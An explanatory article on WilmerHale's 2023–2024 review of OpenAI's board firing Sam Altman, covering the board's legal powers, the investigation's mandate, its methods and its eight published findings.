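# WilmerHale's review of the OpenAI firing: mandate, method and conclusions

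## The November 2023 firing and the agreement to investigate it

The WilmerHale review was an American law firm's inquiry into the dismissal of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he was back in his post within five days. A committee of a reconstituted board then hired WilmerHale, which worked from 8 December 2023 to 8 March 2024. OpenAI published a short summary of the findings that day, the best known of which is that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". How much this finding resolves depends first on what power the directors had in November 2023 and how they described their use of it.

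### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it added a for-profit arm that could take investors' money. According to *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024), the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled OpenAI GP LLC, the general partner of a partnership in which employees and investors held stakes with capped returns. OpenAI GP LLC also managed the operating company below the partnership, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The nonprofit's board therefore controlled the whole structure.

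Investors accepted this arrangement in writing. OpenAI said in 2019 that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and that only directors without one could vote when investors' interests and the nonprofit's mission might conflict. Microsoft invested billions but, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, got no board seat.

OpenAI's January 2016 bylaws, which it filed with California's attorney general as part of its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), set the rules for hiring and firing. The chief executive, like every officer, served "at the pleasure of the Board", which could remove him "with or without cause", subject only to any rights in his employment contract. A decision required a majority of the directors present at a meeting, and more than half of the directors in office had to attend.

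Removing a director worked a little differently. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its only members were the directors themselves. Acting as members, a majority of them could remove a colleague, again with or without cause, and they could do it in writing, with no meeting and no notice to the others. The board, in the words of The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, was "answerable only to itself". (The 2016 text capped the board at seven, and the magazine counted eight directors in 2019, so OpenAI had probably amended it by then. The magazine still treated the majority rule as in force in 2023.)

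The board had discretion, meaning it could choose among several lawful decisions, which can include both keeping and dismissing a chief executive. "Without cause" means that OpenAI's directors did not have to prove or even allege misconduct. They still could not act on a whim, because directors owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. Aprill and colleagues stress that OpenAI's directors owed those duties to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes.

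OpenAI has since replaced this structure. A foundation now appoints the directors of a recapitalised company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Dismissing the chief executive has also become harder and now requires two-thirds of the for-profit's non-employee directors, according to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports his analysis.

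### Six directors, four votes

On the morning of 17 November, the board had six members (Axios, *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president*, 2023). Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and a scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

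Three people had left the board earlier in 2023, and the remaining directors could not agree on replacements, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*. That left six directors, so four votes made a majority. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to remove Altman, according to *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board members*, a Washington Post story syndicated in The Day. OpenAI later referred to the directors who removed Altman as "the prior Board".

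OpenAI (2023) announced the decision in a post on its website. It said that the board, after "a deliberative review process", had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in doing their job. It added that the board "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI". OpenAI gave no example of anything Altman had misstated or held back. Some of the evidence behind the board's conclusion about his candor became public only in 2025 and 2026, in sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit.

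The post covered several separate decisions. Altman lost both his job as chief executive and his seat on the board. Brockman lost his board seat and his position as chair, but the board wanted him to stay at the company and report to the new interim chief executive, Mira Murati, who had been chief technology officer. OpenAI wrote that Brockman would be "stepping down as chairman" and then listed a board of four without him, but it did not say outright that the board had removed him. In his own account, which Axios printed in full, Brockman said Sutskever had told him on a video call that the board was removing him. He resigned from the company the same day.

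The difference matters because the review, as OpenAI described it in March 2024, covered both men's removal from the board as well as Altman's termination as chief executive. It also matters because Altman got his job back in November 2023 but regained his board seat only after the review.

### Five days

According to Brockman, Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday night asking to talk at noon on Friday. Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him that he was fired and that the news would go out very soon. Murati had known since the night before. A person familiar with the situation told Axios that Microsoft learned of the firing about a minute before the public did.

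Over the weekend Altman negotiated at OpenAI's offices for his return. The talks failed, and on Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research unit.

Shear posted his plans at about one in the morning, and Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) reproduced the post. He wrote that the process around Altman's removal had been "handled very badly". The first step in his 30-day plan was to hire an independent investigator to "dig into the entire process leading up to this ..." and produce a "full report". This was the first public promise of an inquiry, and it came from someone just appointed by the directors who had fired Altman.

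Without waiting for an investigation, the staff told the directors in an open letter on Monday that "you do not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Fortune (2023) counted more than 500 signatures out of some 700 employees. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 had signed, according to a Financial Times story carried by The Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, who had publicly apologised for his part in the firing, also signed. Aprill and colleagues discount the letter somewhat because many who signed it stood to gain from a company then reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion. The letter was still decisive, because the board could not easily run a company whose workforce had left.

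### What the deal promised

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive, replacing Shear. The new board would have three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only holdover. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley would leave the board, and neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat. The three directors were to appoint a larger board of up to nine, and Microsoft later gained a non-voting observer.

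OpenAI's announcement did not mention an investigation. That part of the deal reached the public through unnamed sources, whose descriptions differ a little:

- Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported a plan for an independent investigation into the events that led up to the firing.
- The Day had the broadest version, in which the inquiry would cover "all aspects of recent events, including Altman's role".
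- The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), carrying an Associated Press story, reported that an investigation announced earlier in the week would continue. This was presumably Shear's.

Platformer, citing people close to OpenAI and its board, counted the investigation among the concessions that the outgoing directors won by holding out. Altman's side had first called for all the directors to resign. By holding out, they also kept D'Angelo on the board and got a say in choosing the new members. The Day's source said the board had "agreed to" an investigation, which sounds less like the board's own demand. Platformer's account fits the incentives better, since the departing directors had the most to gain from an examination of their reasons. But it relies on anonymous sources who probably had a stake, and Shear had already proposed an inquiry before the deal.

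The promise then became vaguer. Shear had spoken of a full report, but the terms Axios and The Day described included no report, deadline or commitment to publish. On 29 November OpenAI released messages to staff from Altman and Taylor. Altman wrote that the new directors would oversee "an independent review of recent events". Taylor instead wrote that an independent committee would oversee the review. Neither man mentioned a report or Altman's role.

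Platformer pointed out at the time that nobody had guaranteed the results would become public. It was also unclear what an investigation would have to find to justify the firing, especially to employees, nearly all of whom had backed Altman.

The new board's members also had different ties to the firing. D'Angelo had voted for it. Taylor and Summers were not on the board at the time, but they owed their seats to the deal that reinstated Altman, and Aprill and colleagues presumed they were friendlier to him than the directors who had left. That is a guess based on circumstances, and Platformer complicated it by reporting that the old board had considered Taylor for a seat before the firing.

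### The explanations in circulation

Because the prior Board gave no details, other people came up with their own explanations for the firing in November 2023. The summary of the review rules out several of them.

The most dramatic explanation for the firing concerned safety. Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery, which other reporting connected with Q*, a model that could solve basic mathematics problems. Platformer's sources denied that the board received such a letter. Shear wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that the directors had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety". His denial does not rule out a more general unease about safety.

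A related theory was that Altman was fired over the pace of the company's work. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg, according to Fortune, that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to turn the technology into products, and that the dispute came to a head around the company's developer conference that month. The New York Times reported that some directors thought Altman was too focused on expansion. He had also clashed with Toner over a paper she co-wrote, which described how the release of ChatGPT had pushed competitors to hurry. Toner denied that the board had wanted to slow the company's work.

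Altman's business interests were another possible reason for the firing. According to The Irish Times, he had a nuclear venture and a cryptocurrency project, and had sought to start a device company and a chip business. Journalists began to look into his investments. However, Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) reproduces a memo that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, sent to staff the day after the firing. Lightcap wrote that no "malfeasance" lay behind the decision and that it had nothing to do with how OpenAI handled its finances, business, safety, security or privacy. He attributed the decision to a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board. Lightcap was not a director, and the announcement had surprised him. He based his account on conversations with the board.

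The two remaining theories were closer to the board's own explanation. One concerned Altman's honesty, the only ground the board gave in its 17 November statement. The Associated Press's source described directors slowly losing trust in Altman and pointed to no serious wrongdoing. The other theory concerned how Altman ran the company and treated the people in it. The Day added that he had also lost an earlier job, as head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator.

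These explanations are compatible. On 29 November Toner wrote that "our decision was about the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Aprill and colleagues argue that a chief executive who is not open with a nonprofit board prevents it from checking whether the company serves its charitable purposes, which at OpenAI include the safe development of AI. On that reading, a director could have voted to dismiss Altman purely over candour, with no particular safety dispute in mind, and still have been concerned that the board could no longer check on safety. This argument is not evidence of what the four directors had in mind.

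### Special committees and privilege

A special committee is a small group of directors that a board assigns to handle one sensitive question, usually because other directors have a personal stake in the answer. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws let a majority of the board set up committees of one or more directors and delegate most of its powers to them. The committee for this review consisted of Taylor and Summers. It excluded D'Angelo, who would otherwise have been judging his own vote. Such a committee can be independent of the people under examination, but it is still part of the company, and a law firm it hires is working for a client, unlike a court or a regulator.

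That relationship gives rise to privilege, the legal protection that lets a client keep its communications with its lawyers, and often the lawyers' interview notes and drafts, out of court and out of public view. Because the protection belongs to the client, OpenAI could choose to publish what WilmerHale told it, but WilmerHale would need OpenAI's consent to do so. A company that discloses part of its lawyers' advice may lose the protection for the rest, and companies often give this risk as a reason for releasing only a short summary.

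Privilege does not make the underlying facts secret. A court can still demand an email that Altman sent in 2022 even if a lawyer has since read it, and a director who described a board meeting to WilmerHale can still testify about it under oath.

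## December 2023 to March 2024: the committee's mandate and how the inquiry was run

OpenAI did not name the members of the Special Committee in its summary of the review. The evidence that they were Taylor and Summers comes from the two men themselves.

### Two directors out of three

On 8 December 2023 Taylor said in a statement that he and Summers had interviewed "several leading law firms" before choosing WilmerHale, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). In a reply published in The Economist the following year, the two men wrote that they had "chaired a special committee set up by the board". A reader's comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* (2024) quotes the reply at length.

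Taylor and Summers, the committee's two chairs, were very probably its only members. The board's only other director while the inquiry ran was Adam D'Angelo, and neither statement mentions him.

D'Angelo still had a part in the process, probably both as a witness and as a director who received the findings. OpenAI wrote that "current and former Board members" had cooperated with the review, and of the three current directors, only D'Angelo had been on the board on 17 November. He would have been an important witness. Sutskever, who had voted with him, testified in October 2025 that D'Angelo was "most likely" the director who had asked him to set out his complaints about Altman in a memo. A LessWrong user posted the testimony as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

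D'Angelo was also one of the directors who received the committee's recommendation. When the review ended, Taylor said, "We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders." If "we" meant the full board, D'Angelo endorsed the return of Altman, whom he had voted to dismiss. WilmerHale's findings may not have changed his mind, since he had stayed on the board in November under a deal that reinstated Altman.

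Altman was involved in appointing Taylor and Summers. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes a text thread between Altman and Microsoft executives, which became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit. On 21 November 2023 Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers was smart "but so mercurial" and too risky. Altman replied that he would accept the arrangement, given his conversations with Summers and the state of things. He also called it "bullshit", said he wanted "to save this", and asked whether the Microsoft executives could live with it.

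So Altman had proposed both members of the committee that was to examine his dismissal, though his texts read as if he was settling for a compromise. Taylor and Summers wrote that the former board, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had asked them to serve. Both accounts can be true, because each side in the negotiation had to agree to the names. That made the committee more independent than one Altman had picked alone. But a conclusion that Altman should go would still have reopened the settlement that put Taylor and Summers on the board.

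### The choice of WilmerHale

Taylor announced the appointment 17 days after the deal for Altman's return. Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, both senior partners in the firm's New York office, led the review. Sahni had been a federal prosecutor in Manhattan and was about to become WilmerHale's managing partner, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023). His clients that year included Caroline Ellison, who cooperated with prosecutors in the fraud case against Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

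Companies hire WilmerHale to defend them and to investigate them. The firm had advised Meta and Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, and in 2021 the video game company Activision Blizzard hired a WilmerHale partner to examine its workplace culture. Bloomberg Law did not report any earlier work by the firm for OpenAI or Altman.

Three days before the appointment, the presidents of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, whom WilmerHale had coached, gave narrow, legalistic answers at a congressional hearing on campus antisemitism. Pennsylvania's president resigned within days. Bloomberg Law therefore described the OpenAI inquiry as a chance for the firm to repair its own reputation. WilmerHale had reason to be careful, since another public embarrassment would have damaged it further. But like any firm that sells investigations to boards, it was also under commercial pressure to be one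 that other boards would want to hire.

### Explaining a dismissal and judging a chief executive

According to the summary, the committee retained WilmerHale to review "the events concerning" the decisions of 17 November. Taylor's December statement similarly referred to the events that led up to the firing. Neither text included deciding whether Altman was fit to run OpenAI in the firm's task.

The two tasks require different evidence. Suppose a director voted to dismiss Altman because she believed he had misreported a colleague's opinion to her. To explain her vote, an investigator has to establish that she believed this, when she came to believe it and how much it influenced her vote. To judge Altman, the investigator also has to find out what the colleague thought, what Altman knew about it and what he told the director. An investigator could explain the vote without answering the other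 questions.

According to OpenAI, WilmerHale evaluated "management and governance issues" that people had brought to the prior Board's attention, along with further issues that the firm identified during its work. This suggests that the committee let the lawyers look beyond the events of a few days in November and gave them some freedom to follow what they found.

It is harder to tell how far they followed it, because OpenAI did not list the issues in either group. "Evaluated" could mean that the lawyers read a complaint and noted it, or that they determined whether it was true. "Governance issues" could also refer to the directors' own conduct, such as their failure to agree on new members. When OpenAI published the summary, Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) pointed out that it did not explain what had caused the "loss of trust" between Altman and the directors.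 The lawyers could properly stop at finding that trust had broken down if their task was to review "events", but to assess Altman's fitness they would have needed to examine whether the directors were right to distrust him.

The mandate covered Brockman's removal from the board, but the published summary contains no finding about his conduct. Sutskever testified that he had sent the directors a critical memo about Brockman as well as the one about Altman. WilmerHale may have examined Brockman's conduct and told the committee what it found, or may have treated his removal as a by-product of the decision about Altman.

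The directors decided who should lead OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that the board expressed its confidence in Altman and Brockman "based on the record developed by WilmerHale" and on the committee's recommendation. It attributed no recommendation to the law firm. Taylor and Summers later also described the judgments as their own, writing that they had considered the former directors' input "as we came to our judgments". In deciding what the record meant for Altman's job, the two directors could also consider anything else they thought relevant, including the company's stability and their own dealings with him.

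No engagement letter for the OpenAI review has become public. In such a letter, a law firm and its client set out who the client is, what the firm will do and sometimes what it will deliver. The letter might show whether the committee asked WilmerHale to test Altman's honesty, whether the firm needed permission to widen its inquiry, and whether the committee ever wanted a written report.

Sally Yates, a former US deputy attorney general who now runs investigations for companies, has said that boards often go wrong by "not defining what it is that the law firm is hired to investigate". Her advice appears in *The audit committee's role in special investigations* (2022), published by Tapestry Networks, which convenes groups of corporate directors. She recommended a clear charge and a written plan, with dates for the main phases, so that the client can hold its lawyers to them. If the lawyers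 later ask to widen the inquiry, she said, the committee should take the request seriously. WilmerHale did identify additional issues, which is consistent with that advice. The public has seen neither a charge nor a plan for the OpenAI review, so it cannot compare what the committee asked for with what it got.

### Documents and interviews

According to OpenAI's brief description, WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents, "evaluated various corporate actions" and conducted "dozens" of interviews with members of the prior Board, OpenAI executives, advisers to the prior Board and "other pertinent witnesses". The firm briefed the committee "several times" on its progress and conclusions.

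The directors who voted for the dismissal could tell WilmerHale their reasons, and their advisers could say what advice they had given and when. Taylor and Summers confirmed that the firm interviewed Toner and McCauley, and wrote that they had provided "ample input". WilmerHale therefore heard directly from at least two of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, so its inquiry deserves much more weight than if it had spoken only to his supporters.

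The rest of the description is vague. OpenAI did not explicitly say that WilmerHale interviewed Altman, although he was an executive and it would be very surprising if the firm had not. It also did not say whether Sutskever or Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, gave interviews. OpenAI did not list employees below executive level as a group of witnesses. It wrote that "many" of them cooperated, which could mean that they gave interviews or just handed over files. The "corporate actions" could be board votes, appointments, transactions or something else.

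An earlier WilmerHale investigation shows that a client can publish more than OpenAI did. In January 2020 the firm began to investigate sexual misconduct allegations against Martin Philbert, the provost of the University of Michigan. It produced a 94-page report, which The Dartmouth's *Hanlon knew of sexual misconduct claims against Michigan administrator while provost* (2020) covered that August. The report gave the number of people interviewed (128) and of documents (over six million), and disclosed that Philbert had refused an interview and declined to provide witnesses. Readers of OpenAI's summary, which is about 400 words long, cannot tell whether anyone refused an interview.

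The gap of about 200 to one in documents matters less than it seems to, because Michigan is a large public university, while OpenAI had about 770 employees and four directors made the decision under review. A few thousand well-chosen emails could reveal more about that decision than a much larger set of less relevant ones.

The figure of 30,000 documents is also hard to interpret by itself. It averages about 330 a day over the whole inquiry, which a team of lawyers could manage. But a single executive can easily produce 30,000 emails and chat messages in a few years. The count also depends on whether the lawyers treated a day's chat conversation as one document or as hundreds.

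### What the totals leave out

In a typical corporate inquiry, lawyers choose whose files to collect, set a date range, and copy email accounts, chat logs and sometimes phones. They then use search terms or software to select what people will read. Each of these choices can exclude an important message, and OpenAI did not disclose any of them for the WilmerHale review.

Sutskever's testimony suggests how widely a thorough inquiry would have had to search. He sent his 52-page memo about Altman to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. A search of company email might therefore have missed it, and WilmerHale would then have needed a copy from one of the directors, a lawyer or Sutskever himself. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. The memo also covered Altman's time at the start-up incubator Y Combinator, years before the firing.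 An inquiry that collected files only from the autumn of 2023 would have had little evidence to check that part against.

Who gathered the documents also matters, because Altman was back as chief executive throughout WilmerHale's review and OpenAI's staff, including its lawyers, worked under him. Yates advised boards to keep the general counsel out of an inquiry that may concern an executive the general counsel reports to. It is unclear whether WilmerHale collected everything itself or relied on the company for part of the work. OpenAI wrote only that the committee had given the firm "the resources and authority necessary" for a comprehensive review.

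OpenAI could open its files to WilmerHale and tell its employees to answer the firm's questions, but WilmerHale, as a private law firm, could not compel anyone outside the company to talk. Former directors and outside advisers took part by choice. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which can compel evidence, reportedly sent OpenAI a subpoena in December 2023 in a separate inquiry into whether the company had misled investors (Bloomberg Government, *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says*, 2024).

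Current employees had a different problem, because anyone who criticised Altman to WilmerHale was criticising a chief executive who had just survived an attempt to remove him, with the support of nearly the entire staff. The firm may have promised to keep names from management, but OpenAI did not describe any such protection in the summary. It announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors on 8 March 2024, the day the review ended.

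The description's most important omission is whether WilmerHale tested the allegations with people who had witnessed the events. Sutskever's memo shows why this mattered. He wrote in it that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for behaviour similar to his conduct at OpenAI. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, Sutskever said he had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it.

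Another passage accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought the new GPT-4 Turbo model had to go before the company's deployment safety board. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon either. He testified that he had believed what Murati told him, and that he later learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

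WilmerHale was well placed to take up that invitation. For the Kwon allegation, it could have asked Murati what Altman told her, asked Kwon what he had said, put both answers to Altman and compared all three accounts with the messages from the time. All three were executives, so OpenAI's description of the witnesses would fit both these interviews and a much thinner inquiry, in which the lawyers asked each executive for a general account of the firing and never raised the Kwon allegation.

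If WilmerHale checked the main allegations in this way, it knew what Altman had done when it concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Otherwise, it may have based that conclusion on allegations that nobody had confirmed or disproved, which would make the conclusion less reliable.

OpenAI published its own short description of WilmerHale's work. Fortune called this text "the published review" and wrote that it "lays to rest" speculation that Altman had been up to something nefarious. The description is good evidence of what the committee concluded from the review, but weaker evidence that the underlying suspicions were unfounded, because it does not identify which suspicions WilmerHale investigated.

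### Ninety-one days under a reinstated chief executive

The review lasted 91 days, from the appointment on 8 December to the announcement on 8 March, and included the year-end holidays. The Michigan inquiry took roughly twice as long. Three months may have been long enough to review a dispute among a handful of people, especially since many of them still worked at the company. But Taylor had promised a "timely" review, and directors at the meeting with Yates acknowledged that businesses always want such inquiries to end quickly. Yates warned them that "efficiency and speed are not necessarily the same thing" and advised against artificial deadlines. There is no public evidence that the committee set one.

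The order of events is a better reason for doubt than the length. A board would normally investigate a chief executive before deciding whether to keep him. OpenAI had already reinstated Altman when it hired WilmerHale, and if the firm had found against him, the new board would have had to consider dismissing him again and risking another staff revolt.

Twelve days into the review, Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor in private practice, told Bloomberg Law that it "feels more like a showpiece" meant to restore the confidence of investors and of employees who had found Altman's removal disruptive. Gaugush was an outsider giving his impression before most of the work could have been done. His remark shows how the inquiry looked to an experienced lawyer at the time, but it is not evidence of how well Sahni and Levin did their job.

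Other lawyers in the same article saw more practical uses for the inquiry. James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, thought that an account of what led to the firing would help the new board make credible decisions. Jason de Bretteville, who advises boards, said that companies generally use such inquiries to find compliance failures and to head off complaints that they did nothing. He added that privilege is part of the appeal and that companies generally have no interest in publishing the findings. Park thought OpenAI might be an exception, because regulators were already looking at its partnership with Microsoft and secrecy would make it seem "like they have something to hide".

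A board can want both to learn what happened and to reassure its staff and investors, but these aims conflict if the facts are not reassuring. OpenAI's behaviour during the review suggested to some observers that it did not expect unfavourable findings. The journalist Eric Newcomer found it "weird" that the company's communications staff were issuing "very pro Altman statements" while the investigation was under way. *An OA update*, a forum post from March 2024 that quotes his remark, gave an 85% chance that Altman would still be chief executive on 1 June.

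People could have expected Altman to stay because they thought the case against him was weak, so a predictable outcome does not prove that the inquiry was rigged. Altman's return to the board also depended on the result, since he did not regain his seat until the committee had heard WilmerHale's conclusions.

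## 8 March 2024: the findings, one by one

OpenAI published the outcome in a two-part web post. The first part was a company announcement, which also covered Altman's return to the board, three new directors and several governance changes. The second was the summary, which OpenAI attributed to the Special Committee.

O'Brien and Hadero reported in *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, an Associated Press story, that WilmerHale did not immediately respond to a request for comment. OpenAI confirmed to a reporter that it would reveal nothing beyond the post, according to Axios' *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (2024). The public therefore knew WilmerHale's conclusions only from OpenAI's account of them.

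### Who concluded what

WilmerHale's part in the post consists of findings about the events of November 2023, which OpenAI introduced with phrases such as "WilmerHale found".

The Special Committee reviewed those findings and recommended that the full board "endorse the November 21 decision to rehire Mr. Altman and Mr. Brockman". By then both men had been back at work for more than three months. OpenAI did not mention any recommendation about a board seat for Altman.

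The full board expressed "full confidence" in Altman's and Brockman's leadership and decided to return Altman to his board seat. Fortune reported that Brockman would rejoin the board too, but OpenAI named only Altman. OpenAI attributed the phrase "full confidence" to the board in the post's announcement and to the committee in its summary, but never to WilmerHale.

Taylor's statement of 8 December, which OpenAI posted, confirms that the committee consisted of him and Summers. They held two of the three votes on the board that received their recommendation. Unless the new directors also voted, which OpenAI did not indicate, the recommendation made the board's decision almost certain.

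### Eight findings

The summary contains eight findings, counting each claim separately. Most concern the prior Board's motive and expectations, or its process and authority to act.

| Finding | Subject | Detail given |
|---|---|---|
| A breakdown in trust led to the firing | The board's motive | No incident, date or cause |
| The 17 November statement was an accurate account of the decision and the reasons for it | The board's motive | Nothing from the statement itself |
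| The board expected to ease "internal management challenges" | The board's motive | No description of the challenges |
| The board did not expect to destabilise the company | The board's motive | None |
| Certain concerns did not cause the decision | The board's motive | Four subjects, all named |
| The board acted quickly, without notice, a full inquiry or a hearing for Altman | The board's process | Four shortcomings, but no dates or names |
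| The board acted within its "broad discretion" | The board's process | No rule or standard |
| Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" | Altman's conduct | No act and no standard |

Only the last finding, that "his conduct did not mandate removal", directly evaluates what Altman did. It is six words in a text of about 400. The other findings mainly concern the people who fired him.

### Why the prior Board acted

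WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the prior Board and Altman "precipitated" the events of 17 November, when the Board fired him. This wording does not assign responsibility for the breakdown. It would be true whether the directors lost trust in Altman because he deceived them or because someone else gave them bad information about him. The prior Board had been much more pointed in November, when it accused Altman of a lack of candour.

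Journalists had already reported a specific dispute that an investigator could have tried to resolve. Unnamed people cited by BNN Bloomberg (2023) said Altman had told some directors that McCauley had said, "Helen's obviously got to go". According to them, McCauley disputed this, and the directors saw such conversations as part of a pattern of manipulation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the account differed significantly from what Altman remembered.

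WilmerHale evidently heard complaints of this kind. On the day OpenAI published the summary, Toner and McCauley said in a statement quoted by O'Brien and Hadero that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight" should not be tolerated. OpenAI did not mention these three complaints in the summary, even to reject them.

WilmerHale also concluded that the 17 November statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This means that the directors had given the public their real reasons for firing Altman, and that their concern about his candour was not a pretext. It does not establish that they were right about him.

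Still, this is the most favourable finding for the former directors. If WilmerHale had found that the accusation about candour was false, it would have been odd for the firm to call the statement accurate and for OpenAI to add nothing further. The finding is therefore weak evidence that the lawyers did not refute the accusation. But the word "candid" does not appear in the summary, so a reader who had not seen the original statement could not tell what the "rationales" were.

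The review found that the prior Board believed firing Altman would "mitigate internal management challenges". OpenAI did not identify these challenges, which could have involved Altman's treatment of his executives or conflicts among the executives themselves. In OpenAI's post of 17 November, the directors had complained about Altman's communications with them, but not about how he managed the company. If easing management problems was one of their reasons for firing him, the post was accurate but incomplete.

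WilmerHale found that the directors did not anticipate that their actions would destabilise the company, though they probably expected some opposition. Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023) reported that the board had foreseen an external campaign against its decision, but not that employees would object almost unanimously.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a massive error by the board. Altman had a reputation for relishing such fights, and the board had neither the staff's trust nor the full support of Murati, its interim chief executive. Mowshowitz also pointed out that Altman could have helped with the transition and moved on to another venture. In the summary, OpenAI attributed the destabilising effect only to the prior Board's actions, but the firing became a crisis partly because Altman and his supporters chose to fight it.

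### The four excluded concerns

The most specific finding is about what did not motivate the prior Board. Its decision "did not arise out of concerns" about any of these subjects:

- product safety or security
- the pace of development
- OpenAI's finances
- OpenAI's statements to investors, customers or business partners

This finding contradicts two popular explanations from November 2023, that the directors panicked over a dangerous discovery and that they fired Altman to slow the company down. WilmerHale interviewed members of the prior Board and read internal documents, so its finding is better evidence on both points than the anonymous reports that started the theories.

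However, the finding covers only the directors' motives. It does not mean that OpenAI's products were safe or that its statements to investors were true. The Securities and Exchange Commission was reportedly looking into whether the company had misled investors, and the four directors' lack of concern about this could not have settled the question.

Altman's outside business interests are missing from the list. "OpenAI's finances" most naturally means the company's money, not its chief executive's investments, so those investments may still have contributed to the firing. The board announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy the same day. That could be a response to something WilmerHale found, but a new board trying to improve governance might well have done it anyway.

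The list also leaves out what Altman told the board, which was the subject of the 17 November accusation. The only statements it mentions are those to investors, customers and business partners. WilmerHale could therefore rule out all four subjects without contradicting the accusation.

Safety may still have affected how much the directors cared about trust. Axios reported in November 2023 that the board saw safely developing ever more capable technology as its primary job, and felt it could not do that job without being able to trust what Altman told it. This gives some support to Aprill and colleagues' argument that candour and safety were connected, although Axios did not name its sources.

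The finding is close to what Lightcap had told OpenAI's staff in his memo the day after the firing. WilmerHale reached a similar conclusion with far more evidence, which makes Lightcap's account more credible. But the summary added little to the memo about why the relationship had broken down. Lightcap had also told staff that the firing was not a response to "malfeasance", but OpenAI included no such general denial in the summary.

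### How the prior Board acted

WilmerHale's findings about process are less favorable to the former directors. The prior Board carried out its decision on "an abridged timeframe", meaning it took less time than it could or should have. OpenAI did not say how long that period was or what it was compared with. The phrase could refer to the hours between the vote and the announcement or to the weeks in which the directors discussed Altman.

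The board also gave no advance notice to "key stakeholders". OpenAI did not name them, but Microsoft, which learned of the firing about a minute before the public did, was surely one. Employees and other investors may have been too.

The remaining two shortcomings, which concern fairness and accuracy, are that the directors acted without "a full inquiry" and without giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns. The word "full" means they may have made a partial inquiry, such as reading documents that executives had supplied. But without hearing from Altman, they could not know whether he disputed the facts, had an innocent explanation or would admit a mistake.

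These findings do not amount to a breach of the rules. Under the 2016 bylaws, the board could remove a chief executive without cause, and OpenAI did not identify any duty to notify Microsoft or hear from Altman first. The directors may have kept their decision secret because they expected a campaign against it and did not want to give Altman time to organise one. OpenAI's account included no explanation from the directors for their haste.

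The board's November post described "a deliberative review process", which could be accurate even though WilmerHale found that there was no full inquiry. Four directors can discuss a chief executive carefully for weeks without investigating the allegations against him. WilmerHale also vouched only for the post's account of the board's decision and reasons, so it did not necessarily accept the board's description of its process.

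### The last two findings

The summary of the findings ends with WilmerHale's conclusion that firing Altman was within the prior Board's "broad discretion", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The reliability of the judgment on Altman's conduct depends partly on what witnesses were willing to tell the lawyers. The Washington Post, in a passage that Mowshowitz quoted, reported that a person WilmerHale interviewed said the firm offered no way to share information confidentially. Axios reported that Altman's critics had worried about this during the inquiry, especially for current employees who might fear reprisals.

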